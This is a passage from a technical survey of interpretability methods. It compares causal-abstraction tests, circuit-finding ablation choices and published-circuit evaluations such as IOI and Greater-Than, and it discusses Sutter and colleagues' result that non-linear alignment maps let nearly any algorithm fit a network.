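The main case study is a small two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$", and the task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The training and test data were two million formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them satisfiable. The model reached 99.76% accuracy on the test data.

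The proposed explanation has three steps. The first layer parses the formula by gathering both of each clause's literals (variables or their negations) at the position of the second literal. The second layer then checks the formula against assignments to its five variables, of which only 32 are possible. Of this layer's 512 hidden units, 34 matter to the answer, and each of them tends to activate when particular assignments satisfy the formula. The last step outputs "satisfiable" if any of the 34 is active.

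In the parsing step, the program's list of clauses matched the one read off the network for every formula in the test set, so $\varepsilon$ for equivalence is at most 0.0000374 with 95% confidence. This result treats "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or $x_0$" as the same clause. If order counts, $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.849. Ignoring order is reasonable because order makes no logical difference and the second layer hardly responds to it, but the result depends heavily on which internal states are treated as the same. Replacing the first layer with the program changed the final answer on about 4.2% of formulas.

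The paper compares two versions of the explanation for the hidden units. In the simpler one, each unit activates if any assignment on its own fixed list satisfies the formula. The other describes each unit with a decision tree, which allows for satisfying assignments that make the unit less active.

| Check on the hidden-unit step | Decision trees | Simple lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted unit states differ from the network's | 0.182 | 0.309 |
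| Replacing the step changes the final answer | 0.0128 | 0.00290 |
| The same, without amplified activations | 0.249 | 0.135 |

The simple lists are clearly worse at predicting what the units do but better at preserving the final answer. Someone who compared only outputs would pick the version that gets the internal state wrong on up to 31% of formulas. This is the paper's best evidence for the need to check an explanation's internal steps.

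The table's last row concerns $\gamma$. When the program marks a unit as active, $\gamma$ writes an activation of 2 into the network, although $\alpha$ counts any value above 0.5 as active. Without this amplification, replacing the step changes the answer on up to a quarter of formulas. So the good scores in the second row depend partly on the value 2, which the analysts chose because it worked.

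Internal checks also require a rule for when two states are equal, and for continuous activations no rule is obviously right. The paper's other case study re-examines Nanda and colleagues' well-known explanation of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. At the second step of that explanation, rounding values to one decimal place gave $\varepsilon = 1$, the worst possible score. Counting two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream instead gave a perfect match, with a bound of 0.000335. The paper acknowledges that this rule removes variation that doesn't affect the answer but also weakens the check on internal behaviour, bringing it close to a comparison of outputs again.

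## Circuit finding as a search problem

Testing for causal abstraction requires a candidate algorithm. When researchers don't have one, they can first look for the part of the network that produces a behaviour and interpret it later. The problem is then to search the network's parts for a set that meets some condition.

The search takes place on a computational graph, whose nodes are operations in the network and whose edges carry one node's output to another node's input. In a transformer, the nodes are usually attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons. Because they all write to the residual stream, each has an edge to every later node that reads from the stream. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the output. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) states the usual search problem as finding a minimal subgraph that keeps the network's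 performance within a margin $\varepsilon$ when everything else is ablated.

A subgraph alone doesn't specify a model that one can run, as *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) points out. Each node in the circuit still needs an input from every node that fed it in the full network, so the problem statement must also define the value to use where an edge has been removed.

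The toy XOR network, with output $y = h_1 - 2h_2$, shows how much this choice matters. The table gives the output of the circuit from the earlier proposal, $h_1$ alone, for three ways of filling in $h_2$.

| Input | Full network | $h_2$ set to 0 | $h_2$ set to its mean, 1/4 | $h_2$ set to its value on (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
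| (1,1) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

The circuit matches the network on three inputs, on none, or on one, depending on what the removed parts output. The claim "this circuit computes the behaviour" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies those outputs.

### What to put in place of the removed parts

Zero ablation is the simplest choice, but later nodes may rely on a component's average output as a constant, and setting the component to zero removes that constant too. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) found zero ablation noisy in practice and used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes the information that varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant.

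The choice of reference set therefore matters. Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which GPT-2 small must identify who receives something. The correct continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". One name occurs twice in every such sentence, and the network needs this information to do the task. Averaging over IOI sentences would preserve it, so they averaged instead over sentences built from the same templates with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the repetition.

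Resample ablation uses patching to delete information. It replaces an activation with one from a run on another input, usually a "corrupted" prompt that resembles the original but calls for a different answer. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", Shi and colleagues change 1973 to 1901, so the prompt no longer implies a number above 73. Less commonly, researchers add random noise to the input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, consider mean and resample ablation more principled than zeros or noise because they keep activations closer to their usual range.

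The search also requires choosing whether to ablate nodes, edges or paths. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Testing whether head A matters only through head B, for example, requires keeping the edge from A to B and ablating A's other edges, which node ablation cannot do. Ablating paths from input to output, as causal scrubbing does, is more specific still, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

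The strictness of the test also depends on its direction. A researcher can run the network on the clean prompt and overwrite everything outside the circuit with corrupted activations, so that information about the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. Running the corrupted prompt and overwriting the circuit with clean activations is more lenient, because the clean signal can leave the circuit and continue along edges outside it.

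Miller and colleagues list six choices in ablating a circuit: the size of the nodes; whether to ablate nodes, edges or paths; the replacement value; the positions in the text; the direction; and whether to ablate the circuit or its complement (everything outside it). No two of the seven earlier works they compared had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues' clearest example of why the choice of ablation matters uses a tiny transformer that the compiler Tracr built from a known program, so there should be no doubt about the right circuit. The program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge from the input to an attention head carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces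 it with an identical copy. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one and scored three search algorithms against it, although all three used or approximated resample ablation. None recovered the circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues scored edge-based versions of the algorithms against the resample-ablation circuit, all three recovered it perfectly. Much of the algorithms' apparent failure came from scoring them on a different problem from the one they were solving.

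Both circuits are valid. In the IOI case, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the network output a name at all, and mean ablation if the goal is to explain only how the network selects which name to output.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for IOI has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has already appeared, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. To judge the circuit, they used the logit difference, which is the raw score the network gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John". Write $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when circuit $C$ runs with everything outside it mean-ablated, $M$ for the full network, and $C \setminus K$ for $C$ with the nodes in $K$ removed. They set three criteria:

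- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of $C$.
- Minimality: for every node $v$ in $C$, there is a set $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

The completeness criterion is meant to detect redundancy. Suppose a network runs two identical circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ in parallel and outputs the OR of their results. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, but it leaves out half of what the network does. It fails completeness for $K = C_1$, because $C_1 \setminus K$ is empty and can't do the task, whereas $M \setminus K$ still contains $C_2$ and can. The minimality criterion also allows for redundancy. In the circuit $C_1 \cup C_2$, removing one node of $C_1$ has an effect only after $K = C_2$ has been removed.

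GPT-2 has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads that normally do something else took over.

The full network scores $F(M) = 3.56$ and the circuit falls short by 0.46, so it recovers 87% of the logit difference. Every node passed the minimality check, some with an effect of only about 1%. The circuit did worse on completeness. Testing every subset of the circuit is infeasible, so Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets chosen by a greedy search to make the completeness gap as large as possible. The random subsets and the classes gave small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the network's original logit difference.

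"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a naive circuit that leaves out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Its score was only 0.1 below the network's, so by faithfulness alone it is better than the paper's preferred circuit. Tests that removed random subsets and whole classes of heads were enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also chose not to ablate the multi-layer perceptrons, so these keep working whichever heads are removed. Ablating all the perceptrons after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on the perceptrons to recover 87% of the behaviour.

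### Circuit queries on a three-unit network

Adolfi and colleagues turn criteria like these into precise queries and generate the variants from a template. They work with multi-layer perceptrons and treat a circuit as a set of units. Given a network $M$, an input $x$ and a whole number $u$, the basic query is to return a circuit $C$ of at most $u$ units such that $C(x) = M(x)$, or report that none exists. The variants differ in three ways. Coverage can be local (given inputs) or global (all possible inputs), size can be bounded by $u$ or left free, and the circuit returned can be any that qualifies, a minimal one, or a minimum one.

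A network with three hidden units is enough to tell the queries apart:

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \text{ AND } x_2, \qquad h_3 = x_1.$$

The inputs are 0 or 1. The output is 1 if any hidden unit we keep is 1, and 0 otherwise, so deleting a unit amounts to zero ablation. The full network outputs $x_1$.

A sufficient circuit reproduces the network's output by itself, so one can run it in place of the network. On the input (1,1), all three units are 1, so each alone is sufficient. Over all inputs, $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_3\}$ are sufficient, but $\{h_2\}$ is not, because on (1,0) it gives 0 where the network gives 1. Testing only (1,1) would give no reason to prefer $h_1$ to $h_2$.

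A sufficient circuit is minimal if no smaller set of its units is also sufficient, and minimum if no sufficient circuit anywhere in the network has fewer units. Here $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_3\}$ are both. The two ideas come apart in, say, a network whose output is 1 if unit $a$ is on or if $b$ and $c$ are both on. When all three are on, $\{b, c\}$ is minimal, since neither unit works without the other, but $\{a\}$ is smaller. A minimum circuit gives the shortest description. A minimal one gives a handle on the circuit's behaviour, because deleting any of its units breaks it. (The converse fails. If two units cancel each other out, deleting either one changes the output, but deleting both leaves it as it was, so checking units one at a time can't establish minimality.)

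Quasi-minimality is a weaker condition than minimality. The query returns a sufficient circuit and one unit whose deletion breaks it. On (1,0), $\{h_1, h_2\}$ is quasi-minimal because it outputs 1, as the network does, and deleting $h_1$ leaves only $h_2$, which outputs 0. It isn't minimal, because $h_2$ contributes nothing. A quasi-minimal circuit is much easier to compute than a minimal one, but the query identifies only one unit the circuit needs, and many of the others may be unnecessary.

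A necessary circuit is a set of units that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit. In the example, the globally sufficient circuits are exactly the sets that contain $h_1$ or $h_3$. Since $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_3\}$ are each sufficient, a necessary circuit must contain both units, and the smallest is $\{h_1, h_3\}$. Deleting a necessary circuit always breaks the network on some input, however much redundancy there is, because the remaining units share no member with the deleted set and so can't be sufficient. Adolfi and colleagues elsewhere describe necessary circuits differently, as the units that all minimal sufficient circuits share. On that reading, the necessary circuit here would be empty, because $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_3\}$ have no unit in common.

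The remaining queries are about changing the full network:

- Circuit ablation asks for a set of units whose deletion changes the output on a given input. On (1,0) the smallest such set is $\{h_1, h_3\}$, and on (1,1) it is all three units. On (0,0) there is none, because deleting units can't turn this output on.
- Circuit clamping fixes units at a chosen value instead of deleting them. On (0,0), clamping any one unit to 1 changes the output.
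- Circuit patching asks for units that carry a target behaviour from one input to others. Patching any single unit with its value on (1,1) makes the network output 1 on (0,0). Going the other way, from (0,0) into (1,1), takes all three. The answer shows where to intervene in order to steer the network on the inputs of interest.
- Circuit robustness asks whether the output survives every deletion of up to $k$ units from a given set. With all three units in the set, the answer on (1,1) is yes up to $k = 2$, and on (1,0) it is yes only for $k = 1$.

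Adolfi and colleagues also formalise the old idea of a gnostic neuron, a unit that responds to one concept and not to others. With a threshold of 1, $h_2$ is a perfect gnostic neuron for "both inputs are on", as opposed to the other three input combinations. It also has no effect on the full network's output for any input.

Deleting $h_1$, $h_2$ or $h_3$ alone from the full network doesn't change its output on any input, so a method that ablates one component at a time would score all three as unimportant. Sun's "soft circuits", which give each edge a number instead of including or excluding it, have the same problem, because the number is the change in performance after ablating that edge alone. Trained networks can behave similarly. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges. For IOI, cutting the whole concentrated circuit reduced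 median accuracy to 0.52, compared with 0.98 for cutting the same number of random edges, but only 15% of the circuit's edges mattered individually.

The criteria of Wang and colleagues give another answer for the three-unit network. Let $F$ be the share of the four inputs on which the output is right. The circuit $\{h_1\}$ is perfectly faithful, but removing $K = \{h_1\}$ from both the circuit and the network leaves the circuit right on half the inputs and the network right on all of them, a gap of 1/2. For $\{h_1, h_3\}$ the worst gap is 1/4. Only the whole network has a gap of zero for every $K$. It also passes the minimality check, since even $h_2$ raises the score from 1/2 to 3/4 once the other two units are removed. The right circuit therefore has one unit if it must be a minimum sufficient circuit, two if it must be necessary, and three if it must be complete.

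These words have also drifted. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a normalised faithfulness score,

$$\frac{F(C) - F(\emptyset)}{F(M) - F(\emptyset)},$$

where $F(\emptyset)$ is the score with everything ablated. It measures completeness by removing the circuit from the network and comparing the result with $F(\emptyset)$. That tests one subset, $K = C$, where the 2022 criterion covers all of them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), minimality is simply the fraction of the network's edges that the circuit contains.

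Coverage also matters in real models. Sun divided two-number addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number and computed a soft circuit for each in Gemma 2 2B. The subtasks fell into roughly five families. Problems with the longer number first were in a different family from problems with the longer number second, although the order doesn't affect the sum. For some pairs of lengths, the model's accuracy on the two orders differed by more than 20%. The result of a search for "the addition circuit" would therefore depend on the mix of problems in the dataset.

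### Statistical tests of published circuits

In 2024, Shi and colleagues asked whether published circuits met the standards that people informally hold them to. They wrote three idealised standards as statistical hypotheses.

Equivalence means that the circuit and the full network are equally likely to score higher on a random example. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the network's, the hypothesis is $|\Pr(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}| < \epsilon$, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Independence means that the network's score with the circuit removed carries no information about the full network's score. Minimality means that the circuit has no superfluous edges. The minimality test measures how much the circuit's score changes when each edge is removed. Because no edges are known in advance to be useless, the test adds random paths to the circuit and uses their edges for comparison. Removing an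 edge of the original circuit must change the score more than removing 90% of the added edges does.

Two of the six circuits tested came from Tracr programs, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained transformers and performed these tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), completing a year with a later one (Greater-Than), continuing a sequence that has occurred before (Induction), and predicting the next variable name in a Python function's documentation (Docstring).

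| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | reported both ways |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues list Docstring as passing in their main results, but their appendix says that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones. Induction and Docstring both come from toy transformers, and neither of the two circuits from GPT-2 small passed any test.

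The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the network and ignores the size of the difference, so even a circuit that is always only very slightly worse fails. The IOI circuit outperformed the network on 24% of examples and the Greater-Than circuit on 7%. The tests are more lenient with less data, because a circuit passes unless the data reject the hypothesis in its favour. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often a bad circuit would pass.

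In weaker tests, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, so they are not arbitrary subgraphs. But they are larger than they need to be. Shi and colleagues removed edges from least to most important, and could drop about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

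None of these tests measures whether a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of attention heads and perceptron blocks for six tasks in five models. Ablating a task's own circuit generally hurt performance more than ablating a random set of components of the same size and make-up, so most of the circuits pass a test of necessity. But for circuits found with one standard method, ablating other tasks' circuits hurt almost as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific but unstable across examples. The neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example.

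Li and Subramani's comparison of search methods also casts doubt on whether the search finds a definite object. Two methods applied to the same task returned circuits with an overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). One of those methods, applied to two different tasks, returned circuits with an overlap of 0.56.

### How far scores depend on the ablation

Miller and colleagues re-scored the IOI circuit while changing one choice at a time. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit in terms of edges at specific text positions. When it was ablated that way, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full network did. Scores were lower with resample ablation of nodes than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every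 position instead of only those the circuit specifies. Computing the mean over more sentences raised the scores.

The order of averaging and dividing also matters. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives $4/4.5$, or 89%, while averaging the ratios for each prompt gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which hides the variation between prompts. Miller and colleagues found many individual prompts on which the circuit was far from faithful.

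Shi and colleagues found that removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the whole network when they replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, but not when they used zero ablation. This can happen because replacing every activation is equivalent to running the network normally on the corrupted prompt, and a partly corrupted network can easily do worse than that.

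In newer work, circuit scores still depend on the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* found its circuits using activations from corrupted prompts, then re-tested them under mean ablation. Two Docstring circuits, in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, scored 0.00, while one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that this sensitivity rises with the number of ablated edges, since the circuits that still scored well when the ablation method changed generally kept most of the graph. If that's right, the small circuits that people find most useful as explanations are also the ones whose scores depend most on the ablation method.

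In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), patching made good scores substantially easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying, and mean ablation gave more complete ones. Causal scrubbing requires that one can replace any supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes in the training data, and this requirement was much harder to meet than mean ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats accuracy under resample ablation as only an upper bound on what a circuit could do on its own.

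Some results hold across different replacement values. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) concerns models that see examples of addition in which every answer is one too high and continue the pattern. Ablating the heads that add the extra one reduced accuracy on the altered task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean, or a value specific to each prompt. Li and Subramani used zero ablation and reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with means. Both results come from removing components from an otherwise intact network. The Docstring scores that collapsed came from running a small circuit with almost everything else replaced, so the replacement values made up most of what the network computed with.

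*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) fixes a set of attention heads and reports their effect separately under removal and under patching in each of two directions. It does not assume that a single circuit exists independently of the operation used to test it.

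## How many explanations satisfy the definitions

Causal abstraction and circuit finding both define a test that an explanation must pass, but neither limits how many explanations can pass it. For example, the three-unit network had two minimum sufficient circuits, $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_3\}$. Méloux and colleagues call such explanations non-identifiable, a term from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if enough data would determine the values of all its parameters. The model $y = (a+b)x$ is not identifiable, because data can only determine the sum $a+b$. Similarly, explanations are identifiable if exactly one meets a fixed set of criteria for a fixed behaviour.

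### Any algorithm fits if any map is allowed

In causal abstraction, the number of explanations that pass depends heavily on the choice of alignment map. Distributed alignment search only tries rotations and reflections, but the general definition accepts any invertible function of a layer's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test empty. Under five assumptions, every algorithm is an abstraction of every network, and the two agree on all interchange interventions, including those whose values come from runs that were themselves modified. The assumptions are:

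- **Countable inputs.** One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
- **Injective layers.** Two different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- **Surjective outputs.** For each layer and each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer.
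- **Matchable ordering.** The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- **The network solves the task.** It gives the same answer as the algorithm on every input.

Under the last assumption, "every algorithm" means every algorithm that computes the same function as the network. For example, if a large enough network had learned to sort, both insertion sort and merge sort would fit it perfectly.

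The second and third assumptions, injectivity and surjectivity, are the most doubtful. A layer that replaces negative numbers with zero can easily give two inputs the same activations, which violates injectivity. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights is injective with probability 1 if its numbers have unlimited precision. Surjectivity can fail in a language model whose last layer is too narrow for every word in the vocabulary to be the top prediction, although Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

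### How the proof works

The toy XOR network illustrates the construction. Its hidden activations $(h_1, h_2)$ are (0,0) when both inputs are off, (1,0) when one is on, and (2,1) when both are on. The output is $y = h_1 - 2h_2$. The guess that $h_1$ stands for OR and $h_2$ for AND failed under an interchange intervention. Now suppose we can choose any invertible map from $(h_1,h_2)$ to new coordinates $(p,q)$, where $p$ stands for OR and $q$ for AND.

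First, we choose the new coordinates $p$ and $q$ so that either one alone determines the original activations. We send (0,0) to (0,0), (1,0) to (1,1), and (2,1) to (2,2). OR is true when $p$ is at least 1, and AND is true when $q$ is 2.

An interchange intervention takes $p$ from one run and $q$ from another, which can give a pair like $(1,2)$ that no input produces. To continue the run, we need to convert this pair back to activations, and nothing so far determines which ones. We can therefore work out the algorithm's answer for the pair and pick unused activations that the network turns into that answer.

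| $(p,q)$ after the swap | OR | AND | Answer of "OR and not AND" | Activations written back | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | false | false | 0 | (4,2) | 0 |
| (0,2) | false | true | 0 | (6,3) | 0 |
| (1,0) | true | false | 1 | (3,1) | 1 |
| (1,2) | true | true | 0 | (8,4) | 0 |
| (2,0) | true | false | 1 | (5,2) | 1 |
| (2,1) | true | false | 1 | (7,3) | 1 |

The network now agrees with the algorithm on every swap, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. But we could have fitted a different algorithm, "exactly one of OR and AND is true". It gives the same answers on all four inputs and differs only when a swap makes OR false and AND true, where it outputs 1. If we write back (9,4) instead of (6,3) in the second row, the network also outputs 1 there, so this algorithm scores 100% too. If we patch the original units directly, with $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 =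 1$, the network outputs −2, which matches neither algorithm.

Requiring the map to be smooth would not rule out either fit, because a smooth invertible map of the plane can send any finite set of points to any other set of the same size.

The general proof repeats these two steps at every layer. Injectivity ensures that a layer's activations determine the input, so any variable of the algorithm can be computed from them. Because the inputs are countable, there are enough real numbers to give every activation vector that occurs its own value in each coordinate. Surjectivity ensures that there are activations to write back. Networks are continuous, so any activation vector that clearly produces an answer has uncountably many neighbours that produce it too, and the construction always has unused ones available. The spare unit carries the values of earlier variables forward. Without a swap,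 the map and its inverse cancel and the network gives its usual answer, so it must already solve the task.

The toy network also shows why injectivity matters. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) produce identical hidden activations, so no map can fit an algorithm that begins by copying $x_1$ into a variable.

In this construction, the map performs the algorithm's computation. The network's outputs in the table are correct only because we looked up each answer before choosing which activations to write back.

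### Which maps training can find

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but a map this contrived might be impossible to learn. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged and matches variables to sets of units. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in distributed alignment search. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, a neural network whose input can always be computed from its output. Adding layers or widening them can make this map more powerful.

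Their first task was hierarchical equality, with each object represented by four numbers. A small multi-layer perceptron solved it with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both equalities scored well in the early layers and much worse in the third. With the non-linear map, it scored close to perfect in all three layers. The drop in the third layer therefore came from the restriction to linear maps. A researcher who had used only linear maps would naturally conclude that the network computes the equalities early and has merged them by the third layer.

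In the best of five runs, an untrained perceptron with random weights reached an IIA above 80% with the most powerful map. As the network was trained, the IIA of simpler maps gradually caught up.

The second task was indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task. An eight-layer non-linear map applied at the middle layer gave perfect IIA for models of every size with random weights. IIA was lower for the two smallest models after full training, perhaps because their activations had become less varied and harder for the map to use. In the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the same map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training.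 The linear map's score rose roughly along with the model's performance and approached 100% only at the end.

The theorem doesn't cover the random networks, since they don't solve the task. They can still score highly on IIA because a swap usually changes the activations, and the map can then set them to values that produce the algorithm's answer. The network's own wrong answer remains only if the swap leaves the activations unchanged, as when the base and source inputs are identical. IIA can therefore exceed the network's ordinary accuracy, which ought to be a warning sign.

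One algorithm could not be aligned with the network by any map tested. It copies the first object of the equality task into a variable and computes the answer from it in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50%, roughly what guessing achieves on a balanced true-or-false task. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, because further experiments suggest that the hidden layers do preserve the first object. That explanation would agree with the theorem. In practice, some algorithms can still fail the test, though the cause may be the map rather than how the network works.

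### The non-linear representation dilemma

If alignment maps must be linear, an algorithm can fail the test, but the test will miss any variable that the network stores non-linearly. If the maps can be non-linear, nearly every algorithm passes. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

How serious this problem is depends on whether networks store variables non-linearly. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues found a clear case in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. A vector's direction recorded the symbol, and its magnitude recorded the symbol's position. The evidence for language models is disputed. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as evidence of non-linear storage. Geiger and colleagues classify the same finding as a linear feature with more than one dimension, and say there is no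 known example of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. Insisting on linear maps is therefore known to miss variables in some small networks, but it is not known whether it does so in large models.

### Limiting the complexity of the map

The obvious response is to allow non-linear maps but limit their complexity. Researchers have also debated how complex probes, the classifiers that predict a concept from activations, should be. A powerful enough probe can learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. Some researchers proposed checking how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, others reported accuracy at each level of complexity, and others penalised probes with longer descriptions. Sutter and colleagues say this debate was never settled.

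One usable rule is to compare a map's score on the trained model with its score on a random one. The eight-layer map scored about as well on a random Pythia model as on the fully trained 410-million-parameter one, so its high score on the trained model isn't evidence of what the model learned. The linear map passes this check, but that doesn't prove that the variable it finds is really there. Its IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task itself. Sutter and colleagues admit that they lean towards the linear hypothesis in this experiment and can't justify the preference formally.

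Complexity may also be the wrong thing to limit. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for hierarchical equality with two intermediate values. $D_1$ records whether $x_1 = x_2$, and nothing else ever uses it. $D_2$ computes the complete answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies $D_2$. Now define

$$E_1 = D_1, \qquad E_2 = [D_1 = D_2].$$

This translation is invertible, and on every input $E_2$ is true exactly when $x_3 = x_4$. Swapping in $E_1$ from another run and translating back overwrites $D_2$ with $[E_1 = E_2]$, the algorithm's new answer. The circuit therefore passes every interchange intervention for the algorithm that compares the two equalities, even though its only record of the first equality has no effect on its output. The translation is about as simple as a non-linear map can be, so only a very strict limit on complexity would exclude it. No rotation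 of $D_1$ and $D_2$ achieves the same result.

### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

A second response is to test the map on inputs it wasn't trained on. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, because it stores a separate entry for every combination of values. Sutter and colleagues trained a map for indirect object identification on one set of names and tested it on another, where its IIA was low.

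However, the near-perfect scores for random networks were also measured on held-out data. The maps generalised to new examples of the same kind and failed only when the names were new. Whether a map passes therefore depends on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs, and no definition of causal abstraction specifies how much they should differ.

Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation matters because people usually want an explanation to cover more than the behaviour they have already observed. Suppose a child can do the equality task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child does it by comparing two judgments of sameness, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, once they can tell "up" from "down". Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how well a language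 model would do on altered versions of a task, such as checking whether a price falls within a range when the currency is different.

A failure to generalise is harder to interpret. If the algorithm stops matching the network when arrows appear, the map may have been fitted to noise, or the network may have a real variable that covers only shapes and faces. Geiger and colleagues take the second view in the child's case and would say that the variable represents sameness within a limited domain. But almost any map can match the network if the domain is narrow enough, so anyone who takes this view must also say in advance how widely the explanation should apply.

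### The older argument about rocks and computers

Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to a debate in the philosophy of mind. Early accounts held that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping takes its successive states to the states of the computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this standard is too easy to satisfy. Even a rock would run every program, because its physical state changes from moment to moment and one can label its successive states with the successive states of any program.

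The usual answer was to require more than a matching sequence. David Chalmers required that the system divide into parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect each other in the corresponding ways, even in circumstances that never arise. The rock fails this requirement because the labels don't specify what it would have done on another input. Causal abstraction is a precise version of the requirement. Geiger and colleagues point out that, according to the theorem, causal abstraction has the same problem if people may divide the system into parts in any way they like.

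One remedy is to admit only "natural" ways of dividing up a system. Another is to start from an independent theory of what the system's internal states represent and admit only mappings consistent with it. Both restrictions need a justification from outside the theory of causal explanation, because causal explanation is meant to show how to control a system and what would happen if things were different, and an unrestricted mapping already does both.

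Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition. On their view, a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, but few of these claims of implementation explain anything. They also suggest reading the theorem as a method for controlling a network through any suitable algorithm. This control is of little use in the toy example, because we had to know the algorithm's answer already to write back the right activations, and we could have written that answer directly into the output.

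They also write that such maps are very hard to find, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This holds only for the algorithm that copies the first object. The reversible networks learned high-scoring maps for the other algorithms in the equality task and for indirect object identification.

Geiger and colleagues say that an explanatory mapping, unlike a contrived one, uses parts "native to how the system works". They expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the task, and they don't define it. The permissive definition is precise but accepts nearly everything, and there is still no definition of the narrower notion that would be useful.

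### Counting every explanation of a small network

The theorem relies on unusual maps, but Méloux and colleagues show that multiple explanations satisfy the definitions even under ordinary restrictions. They trained perceptrons small enough that a computer could list the candidate explanations and test each one.

Their main example is a neural network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units. They searched once starting from circuits and once starting from algorithms.

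1. **Circuits.** They ran every subgraph that connects the inputs to the output as a network of its own, with everything else deleted. A circuit is perfect if it gives the right answer on all the validation data.
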